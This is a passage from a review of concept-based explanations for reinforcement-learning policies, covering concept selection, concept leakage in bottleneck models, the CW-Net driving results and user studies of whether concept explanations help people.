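Finding the best list of concepts can be extremely slow in theory, but it took under ten minutes in every test. Pong's 228 candidate concepts allow an enormous number of combinations, but only 1,951 combinations occurred in 200,000 steps of play.

The researchers' theorem guarantees the smallest possible worst error if the program separates pairs strictly in order of distance. They dropped this requirement because it made results worse in practice, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested. That version minimises the total error instead, and a list with a low total error can still fail to separate two states that are dangerously different.

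A variant, DRS-log, accounts for mistakes by the concept predictor. If a concept is true in one state and false in another, and the predictor is right with probability δ, its two estimates differ with probability δ² + (1 − δ)². At 95% accuracy that is about 90%, so the variant favours lists in which several concepts separate the important pairs of states.

### Results in games and in a diabetes simulator

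The researchers compared DRS with three other ways of choosing a quarter of the candidate concepts: picking at random, picking those that vary most, and picking those that best account for differences in the Q-values. With perfect concept values, DRS scored 159% more than the best alternative in CartPole, 28% more in a grid puzzle with a key and a door, and 5% more in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. When a network estimated the concepts from images, DRS or DRS-log was the best or close to it in all four games.

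The healthcare test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Every five simulated minutes, the policy chooses an insulin dose based on quantities such as blood sugar, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body. It loses reward when blood sugar goes too high or too low. The concepts were simple thresholds on these quantities, which the researchers had set by hand. DRS scored 44% more than the best alternative in this test. This shows that DRS can pick useful thresholds, but no patient or doctor took part, so the test doesn't show whether a doctor would find them sensible.

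In the grid puzzle, DRS kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which neither simple rule selected. Direction matters because the result of a command to move forward depends on it.

Selecting concepts well should also make corrections more valuable, because a helper then spends time on concepts that affect the action. In LICORICE's DoorKey task, for example, correcting "door open" alone could change what the agent did. To test this for DRS, the researchers undertrained the concept predictors and then corrected a random half of the concepts. The reward for DRS policies was 40% higher than for the best alternative in CartPole and 87% higher in the grid puzzle, but only 4% higher in Pong and 0.5% higher in Boxing.

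Much of that advantage existed before any corrections. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the DRS policy's reward by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. The experiment shows that a well-chosen list of concepts works better with or without corrections, but it gives weaker evidence that corrections help more when the list is well chosen.

DRS cannot add a concept that is missing from the candidate list, so it doesn't solve the problem of incomplete lists that Niedermayer and colleagues raised about Agua. It also selects concepts using only the states that the original policy visited. If no cyclist came near the car during the recorded drives, "close to cyclist" separates no pairs, and DRS has no basis for keeping it. A safety engineer would want to add such concepts by hand, even if that lowered the reward somewhat.

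### Concepts that nobody named

The option that takes the least effort is to do without labels and let a program find the concepts. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) does this for agents that play Go on a small, seven-by-seven board. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory. The method records a trained agent's embeddings during play and sorts them by similarity into 64 groups, each of which counts as a concept. A new decision head then receives only the number of the current group, from C0 to C63, and chooses a move.

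Even with this extremely narrow bottleneck, the main agent won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% without the bottleneck. To find out which concepts mattered, Pravetz made the agent play a random legal move whenever the position fell into a certain group. Removing C16 in this way cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%, although C16 covered only 15.4% of positions. Removing C47, the most common concept at 33% of positions, cut it only to 90.6%, so how often a concept occurs is a poor guide to its importance.

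The experiment shows that good moves matter more in the C16 positions than elsewhere, but not that those positions share an idea a Go player would recognise. Random moves would lose games in any set of critical positions, whether or not those positions shared an idea. In a second test, Pravetz replaced the current group number with another, and the chosen move changed 69.4% of the time. This is also unsurprising, because the group number is the only information the decision head receives.

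GnuGo was also easy to exploit. Another agent, which had learned by imitating GnuGo, put every position into a single group, so it responded to them all in the same way. It still won 98% of its games. Beating GnuGo on this board evidently doesn't require much strategy, so a high win rate is weak evidence that the 64 groups capture any strategy.

The groups are not very stable. When Pravetz repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the agreement between the results was 0.214, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A looser measure gave 0.587, which suggests that some structure persists, but another run may not produce a close equivalent of C16. The method also failed in Breakout, where the reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as for random play. Pravetz explains that the method groups frames that look alike, even when the ball is moving in different directions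 and the paddle needs to go opposite ways.

Pravetz's main purpose was to transfer skill from one agent to another, which doesn't require names for the groups. A program matches each group in one agent to a group in the other and copies the moves across. Two of the six transfers worked, with win rates of 69.5% and 76.4%.

The loss is much greater for a person who wants an explanation. A safety driver can check "approaching stopped vehicle" by looking at the road, but an observer can't check "The agent played here because of C16" against the board. Nobody can measure the accuracy of C16, because there is no true value to compare it with. As with CMQ's unnamed concepts, nobody can correct it either.

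People could try to name the groups afterwards. Describing 20 positions from each of the 64 groups would take 1,280 descriptions, far fewer than the number of labels needed to cover every state in training. They would then need to test the names, for example by checking whether a second player who had read only the descriptions could sort new positions into the right groups. If the second player could not, the groups may have no description that a person could use, and naming them would only make the explanation look clearer than it is.

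## Do the concept values mean what their names say?

A person can check whether a named concept's value matches the situation, but a value that matches may still carry other information that the decision head uses. This is called leakage, and it can occur even when every concept prediction is correct.

### How a correct value can carry extra information

Suppose a car has come up behind a stopped vehicle and has to pass it on the left or the right. The concept list includes "stopped vehicle" but nothing about which side is clear. After training, the concept predictor outputs 0.97 when the left is clear and 0.91 when the right is clear. A person reads both values as "yes", and both are correct. The decision head computes

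score for passing on the left = 100 × (value − 0.94)

This gives +3 for 0.97 and −3 for 0.91, so the head picks the clear side with a probability of about 95%, using a difference unrelated to whether a vehicle has stopped.

A correction can now do harm. If the safety driver confirms the stopped vehicle by setting the value to 1, the score becomes +6, and the car goes left even when only the right side is clear.

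Joint training rewards the gap between the two values. The table compares the average losses with and without it, if each side is clear half the time:

| | 0.97 in both cases | 0.97 for left, 0.91 for right |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Task loss | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Total with λ = 1 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

The gap barely increases the concept loss but almost eliminates the task loss. Equal values would give the lower total loss only if λ were above about 20. Even then, training could shrink the gap and increase the weight to compensate. Values of 0.970 and 0.964 with a weight of 1,000 would produce nearly the same scores with a tenth of the extra concept loss.

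Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes this extra information, because 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1. The decision head then has no input showing which side is clear, and the engineer can tell from the poor driving that a concept is missing. A jointly trained predictor could still encode the clear side by outputting 1 for a cyclist who isn't there, but an engineer could notice the resulting drop in concept accuracy.

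In Park's tests on pictures of everyday objects, rounding lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. But rounding works badly for some of a policy's concepts. A driver needs to know whether the next vehicle is 5 or 50 metres away, and rounding that distance to 0 or 1 would discard most of the information the driver needs.

### Why predicting a concept is not enough

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the concept loss. The loss requires each neuron to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't stop the neuron from containing more. In the worst case, a neuron could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

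Their remedy adds the missing half of the requirement. Besides predicting the concept from the neuron's value, the model must be able to predict the neuron's value from the concept. This is an information bottleneck, a limit on what a value may contain beyond what it is for. For a yes-or-no concept, it reduces to a target of +3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false:

L = L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

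Here zⱼ is the neuron's raw value, tⱼ is its target, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities 0.97 and 0.91 correspond to raw values of about 3.5 and 2.3, and the penalty pulls both towards 3. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the gap of 1.2 between the two values unreliable. To correct a concept, a person can enter its fixed target, whereas Koh and colleagues used percentiles to choose the number.

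To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of each picture off the concept list. They measured how much the neurons' values reduced uncertainty about those properties for someone who already knew the true concept labels. The table compares an ordinary concept model with one trained under the strongest penalty.

| Pictures | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalty |
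|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts were other properties of the scene, which reveal little about shape. The ordinary model still named nearly every shape correctly and got every concept right. It could not have worked out the shapes from the concepts, although anyone who judged it by those two scores would conclude that it had.

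The neurons also contained information that was useless for the task, such as the viewing angle in Shapes3D. Leakage therefore occurs even when it doesn't help with the task, although it is worse when it does. Even the weakest penalty removed this information completely.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower task accuracy should not count against their method, because the lost accuracy depended on information outside the concepts. This argument is fair for the simple objects. On CIFAR-10, however, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points and removed hardly any of the extra information. The researchers acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied pictures. A moderate penalty may be better in practice, since corrections worked best with weak and medium penalties on CIFAR-10 and the birds.

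### Two scores for leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure leakage in any model that has true labels for its concepts. It uses mutual information, I(a, b), which is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. The total uncertainty about b is its entropy, H(b).

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a predicted concept ĉᵢ reveals about the right answer y than the true label cᵢ does:

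CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Suppose the car has to go left half the time, so H(y) is 1 bit, and the presence of a stopped vehicle gives no information about the direction. The true concept label then supplies 0 bits. If the predicted concept value always reveals the direction, it supplies the whole bit, and the score is 1.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) is the same comparison for pairs of concepts. For example, it is high if the value for "stopped vehicle" reveals more about the value for "close to cyclist" than their true labels reveal about each other.

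Models with similar concept accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. On one set of artificial images, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that predicted essentially every concept and answer correctly. They then gave each model the true concept labels in place of its own predictions. The model trained with λ = 0.1 still got every answer right, but the one trained with λ = 0.01 got only about a third right.

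The researchers used this loss of accuracy to test their scores. For each model, they subtracted the accuracy of the model's own decision head when given the true labels from the accuracy of a new head trained on those labels. Across eight datasets, the loss had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with CTL and 0.41 to 0.86 with ICL. An older leakage score did worse on most datasets, and its correlation was about zero on skin lesions.

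The paper calls the new scores "strongly predictive" of behaviour under intervention, but this description fits the weaker results less well. For skin lesions, the CTL score's correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. The scores are useful for comparing designs and finding which concepts leak, but an engineer should still correct some concept values and check how the model responds.

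Bad labels can also raise leakage scores. If the labels miss many stopped vehicles at random, a good concept predictor may reveal more about braking than the labels do, and CTL will count the difference as leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) found that 72 of 123 papers on concept models used the bird photographs, whose labels contain human errors. It provides generated pictures of robots instead, in which a program sets every body part and the classification rule. Driving simulators could serve the same purpose for policies.

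### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues found four main causes:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero. With λ above about 10, training often failed at the task or leaked more again.
- **Values that can hold too much.** Raw scores leaked more than probabilities, even with a large λ.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
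- **A decision head that is too simple.** When the answer depended on combinations of concepts that a weighted sum can't express, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last cause is a problem for anyone who chooses a weighted sum for its readability. The weights may be easy to read only because the concept predictor does the complicated part of the calculation and encodes the result in the concept values.

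They advise first training several decision heads on the true labels alone. If even a flexible head performs poorly, the concepts don't contain enough information, and the engineer should find more concepts or give up on a concept model for that task. If only the weighted sum performs poorly, the problem is the head. The engineer should then choose the simplest form of value that fits the labels and tune λ using the two scores.

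Training the two parts in sequence does not fully solve the problem. It removes the reward for creating a gap between 0.91 and 0.97, but a gap may exist anyway, perhaps because stopped vehicles are easier to see when the left lane is empty, and the decision head can learn to use it. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier findings that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones. A head trained only on true labels of 0 and 1 cannot learn to use such gaps because it never sees them.

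Some policies avoid the problem by design. The SCoBots that played Atari games computed relations such as "distance to the ball" with fixed formulas, so training on reward could not change what those relations meant.

### Wrong concepts without leakage

A concept value can also fail by measuring the wrong thing. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept predictor faithful if it makes the smallest possible error on the true concepts in the situations where people will use it. They found that unfaithfulness and leakage can each occur without the other.

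They identify consistent labelling errors as another cause, besides concept pictures that differ from the task. They argue mathematically that a wrong label changes what the predictor learns only if the error is correlated with the encoder's activity. Errors from randomly flipped labels largely cancel out. But if a labelling program marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the errors reinforce each other and the predictor learns to detect water.

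They tested this on their artificial pictures of coloured shapes, again comparing each trained head with the correct rule. Three of the models learned from labels that other neural networks had generated.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained head | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
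| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained heads hid the difference between good and useless concepts. With Grounding DINO's labels, the concepts were 85% accurate, yet applying the correct rule to them did little better than guessing among the 36 classes. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, which lowers concept accuracy only slightly when most concepts are absent.

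Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking label sources by how strongly their errors correlate with the encoder's activity. Grounding DINO ranked best among the three networks by that measure, although its concepts did worst with the correct rule. The correlation helps explain how a predictor goes wrong, but testing the concepts with a known rule better shows whether they are usable. Driving has no such rule, so engineers have to rely on labels that somebody has checked.

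### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model that uses only the listed concepts can't identify a reptile if nobody listed "scales", so an accurate model has to get the missing information some other way.

The position paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must cover what the listed concepts leave out, and the information about each listed concept must stay in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong answers given after every concept has been set to its true value:

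L_int = L_Y(f(g(x) with all concepts corrected), y)

The main demonstration used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A model with a side channel of 500 unnamed values, trained with a strong version of this penalty, identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, and the leaky model also had higher average accuracy over all stages of correction.

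Espinosa Zarlenga then compared which inputs mattered most to the decision heads of the model trained with the penalty and the non-leaky model. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights were on the same concepts in both models. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who call the non-leaky model interpretable wouldn't also call the model trained with the penalty interpretable.

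One answer is that the five largest weights may account for little of the decision. If five named concepts each contribute 2 to a score and 500 unnamed values each contribute 0.1, the named concepts add only 10 of the total 60. The concept values can't explain the leaky model's advantage of 26 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but considers them useful, and points out that a non-leaky model with the same list can't fully explain the right answer either.

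Parisini and colleagues argue that responding well to corrections doesn't show that a concept embedding model is free of leakage. These models, which Espinosa Zarlenga helped develop, represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "true" and one for "false", and a correction selects one of the lists. The network can often predict from the picture which list a truthful correction will select, so it can put more information about the answer in that list. Correcting the concept then improves the answer partly by revealing this information. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on two of their five datasets.

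The two papers differ less on the facts than on what a concept model is for. Benign leakage is worth accepting if a radiologist wants an accurate model that takes corrections, but if a safety driver wants to know why the car stopped, the reason may be in a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make corrections less reliable when inputs differ from the training data, and a policy can reach such inputs through its own mistakes.

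Wrapping a policy makes it harder to avoid choosing between leakage and accuracy, because the wrapper has to copy a policy that may use many things nobody has named. If the concept list leaves some of them out, the wrapper must either leak information about them through its concept values or disagree with the policy, and training that rewards agreement favours leakage.

### What could explain CW-Net's results?

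CW-Net's driving performance stayed within 1% of the original planner's, although its concepts had a precision of only 23%. Kenny and colleagues report no leakage test in their preprint, so the explanation that follows is an inference from their design and figures.

Leakage seems likely because several of its known causes were present. Kenny and colleagues trained the concept predictor and the decision head jointly, and passed the head graded concept values instead of 0 or 1. In the smaller of their two datasets, an error on a yes-or-no concept counted one-sixth as much as an error in choosing the path. The frozen encoder had also learned to score paths, so its embeddings contained plenty of information about which path to choose.

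The concept list was also too short to identify a path. Most of its 8 or 10 labels describe the recorded scene, such as being at an intersection, and would be the same for all 146 candidate paths. Even if engineers labelled each path separately, the smaller dataset's labels would allow only 48 combinations. Yet the preprint reports a "ranker accuracy" of 94% and 95% on the two datasets. This appears to be how often CW-Net chose the planner's path. The concept values must therefore distinguish paths in ways that the labels do not.

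Some of that extra information could be harmless. A path that passes nearer to a parked car might get a higher value for "close to another vehicle", which is more detail than the label contains but still fits the name. It would be a problem if the value rose for paths the planner preferred for an unrelated reason.

Other causes could also explain how low precision and good driving occur together:

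- **Values that are too high everywhere.** Kenny and colleagues observed a strong bias towards "close to another vehicle" and "stopped". If every path's value is too high by the same amount, the false alarms multiply but the ranking of paths may not change.
- **Reliance on the better concepts.** The decision head may depend mostly on speed, which CW-Net predicted well, and largely ignore the rest.
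- **Consistently wrong concepts.** The head may have learned to compensate for them, as in the experiments with coloured shapes.
- **Faulty labels.** The reported scores for "following another vehicle" imply that the label applied to only 1% or 2% of scenes. That seems low for city driving, so some of the false alarms may have been correct.
- **A forgiving benchmark.** Many candidate paths may score almost equally well. This can't be the whole explanation, however, if CW-Net really chose the same path 94% of the time.

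An experiment with true labels would distinguish between the main possibilities. Engineers would label every candidate path, for example by computing whether it passes within three metres of another vehicle, and have people check a sample of the labels. They would then train a new decision head on those labels alone and measure how often it chose the planner's path.

Next, the engineers would test CW-Net's existing head without the fine differences in each concept's value. Suppose "close to another vehicle" averages 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. They would replace each value with 0.8 or 0.6 according to the true label. This keeps the bias the head was trained with but removes any information beyond the label.

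| New head trained on true labels | Existing head with averaged values | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the planner | Agrees with the planner | The labels are enough, and the low precision came mainly from values that were too high |
| Agrees | Disagrees | The labels would be enough, but CW-Net uses leaked information or compensates for wrong concepts |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | The list is incomplete, and leakage supplies much of the rest |

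In the middle case, the engineers could check whether each value is at least usually higher when its concept is true. If it isn't, the concept itself is wrong.

The dashboard's value for "approaching stopped vehicle" might be high simply because the planner has chosen a path that brakes. The dashboard shows the concept values of the chosen path, and braking paths in the training data probably often went with stopped vehicles. Kenny and colleagues found that this concept predicted braking across their road tests, but that would be true whether the concept caused the braking or partly measured it.

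The preprint also mentions a fourth road case that the researchers left out of their main results. The car braked for no visible reason while "approaching stopped vehicle" was high, but later analysis traced the braking to the part of the planner that proposes candidate paths, not to the concept. In the online study, people who saw the concept explanation for this case also agreed significantly less with the driver's first account, so the explanation was persuasive even though it did not identify the cause.

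To test this suspicion without retraining anything, engineers could take a recorded scene with an empty road and compare the concept's value for a path that brakes hard with its value for one that drives on. If only the braking path gets a high value, the concept partly measures braking, and its rise beside the traffic cone would be weak evidence that the planner had mistaken something for a stopped vehicle.

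## Do concept explanations help the people who receive them?

A concept value can represent exactly the concept it is named for and still not help the person reading it. Studies of explanations often fail to separate four possible benefits. People may like the explanation, use it to predict the policy's next action, judge better when to distrust the policy, or do their own task better.

### Four meanings of "helpful"

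| Outcome | Usual measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of clarity, satisfaction or trust | People can like an explanation that misleads them |
| Predicting the next action | Share of actions that people predict correctly | Some actions are easy to guess anyway |
| Knowing when to distrust | Match between people's trust and the system's performance, case by case | Requires cases where the system fails |
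| Doing the task better | Accuracy or score with and without the explanation | The system's advice may help without any explanation |

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, so researchers often use them in place of the others. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated whether they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves. In a prediction test, like the one in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), people say what the agent will do next and researchers check their answers. The difference matters because people judge their own understanding badly. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to identify an agent's goal, and their overall ratings of confidence, ease and understanding did not correlate with their accuracy.

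Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that prediction tests have limits too. An explanation that mentions the next action gives participants the answer, and predicting one action out of thousands reveals little about the agent's strategy. They also suggest asking which change to the situation would make the agent act differently, a question the safety driver who blamed the traffic cone would have got wrong.

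Trust is easy to measure wrongly. *ReShap* (2026) describes a "trust calibration" task in which people rate how much they trust an agent's decisions on a five-point scale. These ratings measure how much people trust the agent but not whether it deserves that trust, which is what calibration is about. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) instead compares people's judgements with the system's performance on the cases they saw.

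Suppose two people each get ten yes-or-no recommendations, eight of them right, and each person accepts eight. One rejects the two wrong recommendations and gets all ten answers right, while the other rejects two right ones and gets only six. Both agreed with the system 80% of the time, so neither a trust rating nor an agreement rate would reveal the difference in their accuracy.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed how far the outcomes can diverge. People looked at photographs of meals with advice from a simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, on whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. The advice came with either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, which is much like a concept explanation, or four pictures of similar meals, which work more like prototypes.

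Two experiments compared ingredient lists with pictures as explanations for an AI's judgments about the fat content of food. In the first, 183 people predicted the AI's answer and were right 64% of the time with either explanation. In the second, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of those who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI with the ingredient lists and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they were right only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the pictures. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that checking a list took more effort, so people accepted the AI's answer instead.

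Among the studies of policies, the PW-Net experiment measured both trust and task performance, while the 120-person study of the self-driving car measured only agreement with a mistaken account.

### Explaining moves to beginners

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tested whether concept explanations could improve people's play in Connect 4, where players drop discs into columns to get four in a row, and Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. Their concepts describe what an action achieves, such as "blocks an opponent win" or "decreases tilt". Each concept must relate to the game's goal, so in chess "king safety" would count but "knight in A4" would not.

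The method learns a shared embedding for moves and explanations. One network turns the states before and after a move into a vector s, and another turns a written explanation into a vector e. The loss for each pair is

(‖s − e‖ − y)²

where y is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. Training therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others towards a distance of 1. At a distance of 0.2, a matching pair has a loss of 0.04 and a mismatched pair a loss of 0.64. To explain a new move, the program picks the nearest explanation from a fixed list, with 9 entries for Connect 4 and 13 for Lunar Lander.

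Das and colleagues wrote rules to label about 300,000 moves by an expert policy in each game, then swapped the explanations to create mismatched pairs. The trained model nearly always found the right explanation in Lunar Lander, and did so about 86% of the time while a Connect 4 agent was learning.

The same model also helped to train the agents. When it retrieved a meaningful explanation for a move, the agent received an extra reward. In Connect 4, this was 1 point for taking the centre or making three in a row, 5 for blocking a win and 10 for winning. The agent learned faster than one without these rewards, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper's text puts the difference at about 200,000 training samples and a caption puts it at about 200 training steps. In Lunar Lander, the agent did about as well as one with the game's existing reward function, which is unsurprising because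 both the concepts and their point values came from that function.

State2Explanation is not a concept bottleneck, because the agent chooses its move without using the explanation. The model then finds words that fit the move, so any player who made the same move in the same position would get the same explanation. If the agent takes the centre column to prepare a win four moves later, the learner may read that the move "provides center dominance", which is true but may not be why the agent made it. The extra rewards make the agent more likely to value the centre, but an agent trained without them would get the same explanation for the same move.

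### What the beginners learned

The study had 75 participants for Connect 4 and 105 for Lunar Lander, all beginners, with 15 in each group. Everyone played two practice games and three scored games, watched an expert play, and then played three more scored games. The expert was a trained agent, though participants didn't know that. The groups differed only in what they read while watching. The table shows the average change in score per move.

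| Explanation | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The action only | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The action and its estimated value | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts from the written rules | +0.26 | – |
| Concepts from the trained model | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| The same, filtered | – | +0.03 |
| The same, grouped over time | – | +0.10 |
| The same, filtered and grouped | – | +0.16 |

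In Connect 4, the model's explanations clearly beat the three alternatives without concepts. Their advantage over no explanation was large, about 1.2 standard deviations, but with 15 people per group the true effect could plausibly be between 0.4 and 2.

The full explanations did not help people in Lunar Lander. Several concepts, such as slowing the lander, apply at almost every step, so the learner reads nearly the same long sentence over and over. Das and colleagues shortened the explanations by mentioning position or tilt only when it needed urgent correction. They also merged repeated steps, as in "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt." Only both changes together produced a significant improvement over no explanation. Dashboards for policies that act many times a second could have the same problem with repetition.

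However, the scoring favoured the concept groups, because players' scores came from the same rewards that the agents received for achieving the concepts. Someone who had read about the centre column could score higher by playing there more often, without winning any more games. The study shows that people learned to do what the explanations recommended, which helps beginners but is a narrower benefit than playing better overall.

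The result also doesn't show that participants understood the agent, because they never had to predict its moves or recognise its mistakes. An explanation that gives good advice may not need to give the agent's real reason if the aim is teaching, but the real reason matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the agent. Participants were also poor judges of the benefit. People in every group, including those who had read no explanation, tended to agree that their play had improved.

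### Concept models as advisers

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested real concept bottleneck models. In the part of the study most like explaining a policy, 104 people played Blackjack with a model that suggested each move. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. Half the participants used a model that was 98.9% accurate, and the other half used one that was 81.3% accurate.

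Seeing the concepts helped people follow the recommended strategy. With the better model, their moves matched it 91% of the time, compared with 85% for people who saw only the suggestion. With the worse model, the figures were 81% and 78%. Letting people change the concepts was less successful. Only 23 of the 52 people who had this option used it. They agreed with the model more often on the moves where they changed something, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, which suggests that some of the added trust was misplaced.

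*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and gives clearer evidence. It analysed results from 705 people in two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items and got no feedback. The model had six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items.

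| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from showing people the model's answer. Adding concepts raised accuracy by another two to four percentage points, but the overall difference from showing the answer alone was not significant in either experiment. Even people given the most support scored only about three points higher than the 80% the model would have scored by itself.

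On emails the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. This is the best sign that concepts helped people know when to distrust the model. The sparrow experiment did not produce a significant difference of this kind.

### Could people correct the concepts usefully?

People could correct the concept values for the sparrows to some extent. They changed 33% of the wrong values and only 5% of the right ones, so they were mostly fixing real errors. They were right about 88% of the sparrows when they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% when they changed none. With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, and this made no significant difference to their accuracy.

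The concepts probably explain much of this contrast. When two of the researchers labelled the same items independently, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. People are unlikely to correct a "time pressure" label reliably if researchers who have studied its definition disagree about it. Bogani and colleagues also think people were more confident about emails and so needed the model less.

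About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. But people who click on concepts may also look harder at the birds. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion didn't help with the emails, so motivation is unlikely to explain everything. It could still explain part of the gain, because extra effort may help more with an unfamiliar bird than with an email.

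These results are much weaker than those of Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections. Real people left two-thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts unchanged. In a study by Furby and colleagues, 12 dermatology doctors and trainees used a concept model to diagnose skin lesions. Their changes often made the concept values more accurate, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis, so the concepts they changed evidently had little weight in the model.

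### From sparrows to a moving car

When a model helps someone identify a sparrow, the person makes the final decision, but a car's policy acts unless someone stops it, so a driver who ignores the display has in effect accepted the policy's decision. Buçinca and colleagues found that people used explanations differently when they were focused on a task of their own, as drivers are. Tests in which people only study the explanation therefore probably overstate its value to drivers.

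A planner fit for public roads would also fail far less often than the sparrow model, which was wrong on one item in five. That error rate gave people a good reason to keep checking the model, but a driver who has seen hundreds of correct readings may stop checking them.

Correcting concepts is the part least likely to carry over from image classifiers to policies. When someone corrects "striped chest" for a picture of a sparrow, the picture stays the same, and the task is over once the model gives a better answer. In a car, a correction lasts for only one decision, and the scene keeps changing. Blackjack is a little closer to driving because one move affects the next, but the cards don't change while the player decides.

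The finding about clear concepts should carry over better, since a stopped vehicle is about as easy to recognise as a striped chest, though "volatile network conditions" are harder to recognise. The results as a whole apply more directly to engineers than to drivers, because an engineer reviewing a recorded drive can pause it, compare each concept with the scene and try out changes, much as participants did with the sparrows.

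There is little direct evidence on whether concept explanations of policies help people. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) notes that claims of interpretability for concept bottlenecks are rarely tested in human studies, and calls for such studies in reinforcement learning. Balloch's own experiments used a system that helps a simulated robot arm adapt to new tasks. They measured how accurately the system predicted its concepts (91.9% on average) and how well the robot adapted, but not whether the concepts helped anyone understand the robot.

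### How a readable concept can mislead

Wrong explanations can do harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially if they weren't experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, people also did worse afterwards, when they worked without the AI. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when a misleading explanation hid the bias as when a truthful one revealed it.

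A concept's name makes it easy to mistake what the concept responds to. Suppose a policy has a concept called "close to cyclist" that really responds to narrow lanes, because most cyclists in its training data were in narrow lanes. A driver meets 20 cyclists, the first 19 of them in narrow lanes. The concept's reading rises and the car slows for those 19, so the driver reasonably concludes that the car notices cyclists. The reading stays low for the last cyclist, who is on a wide road, but by then the driver has little reason to check it.

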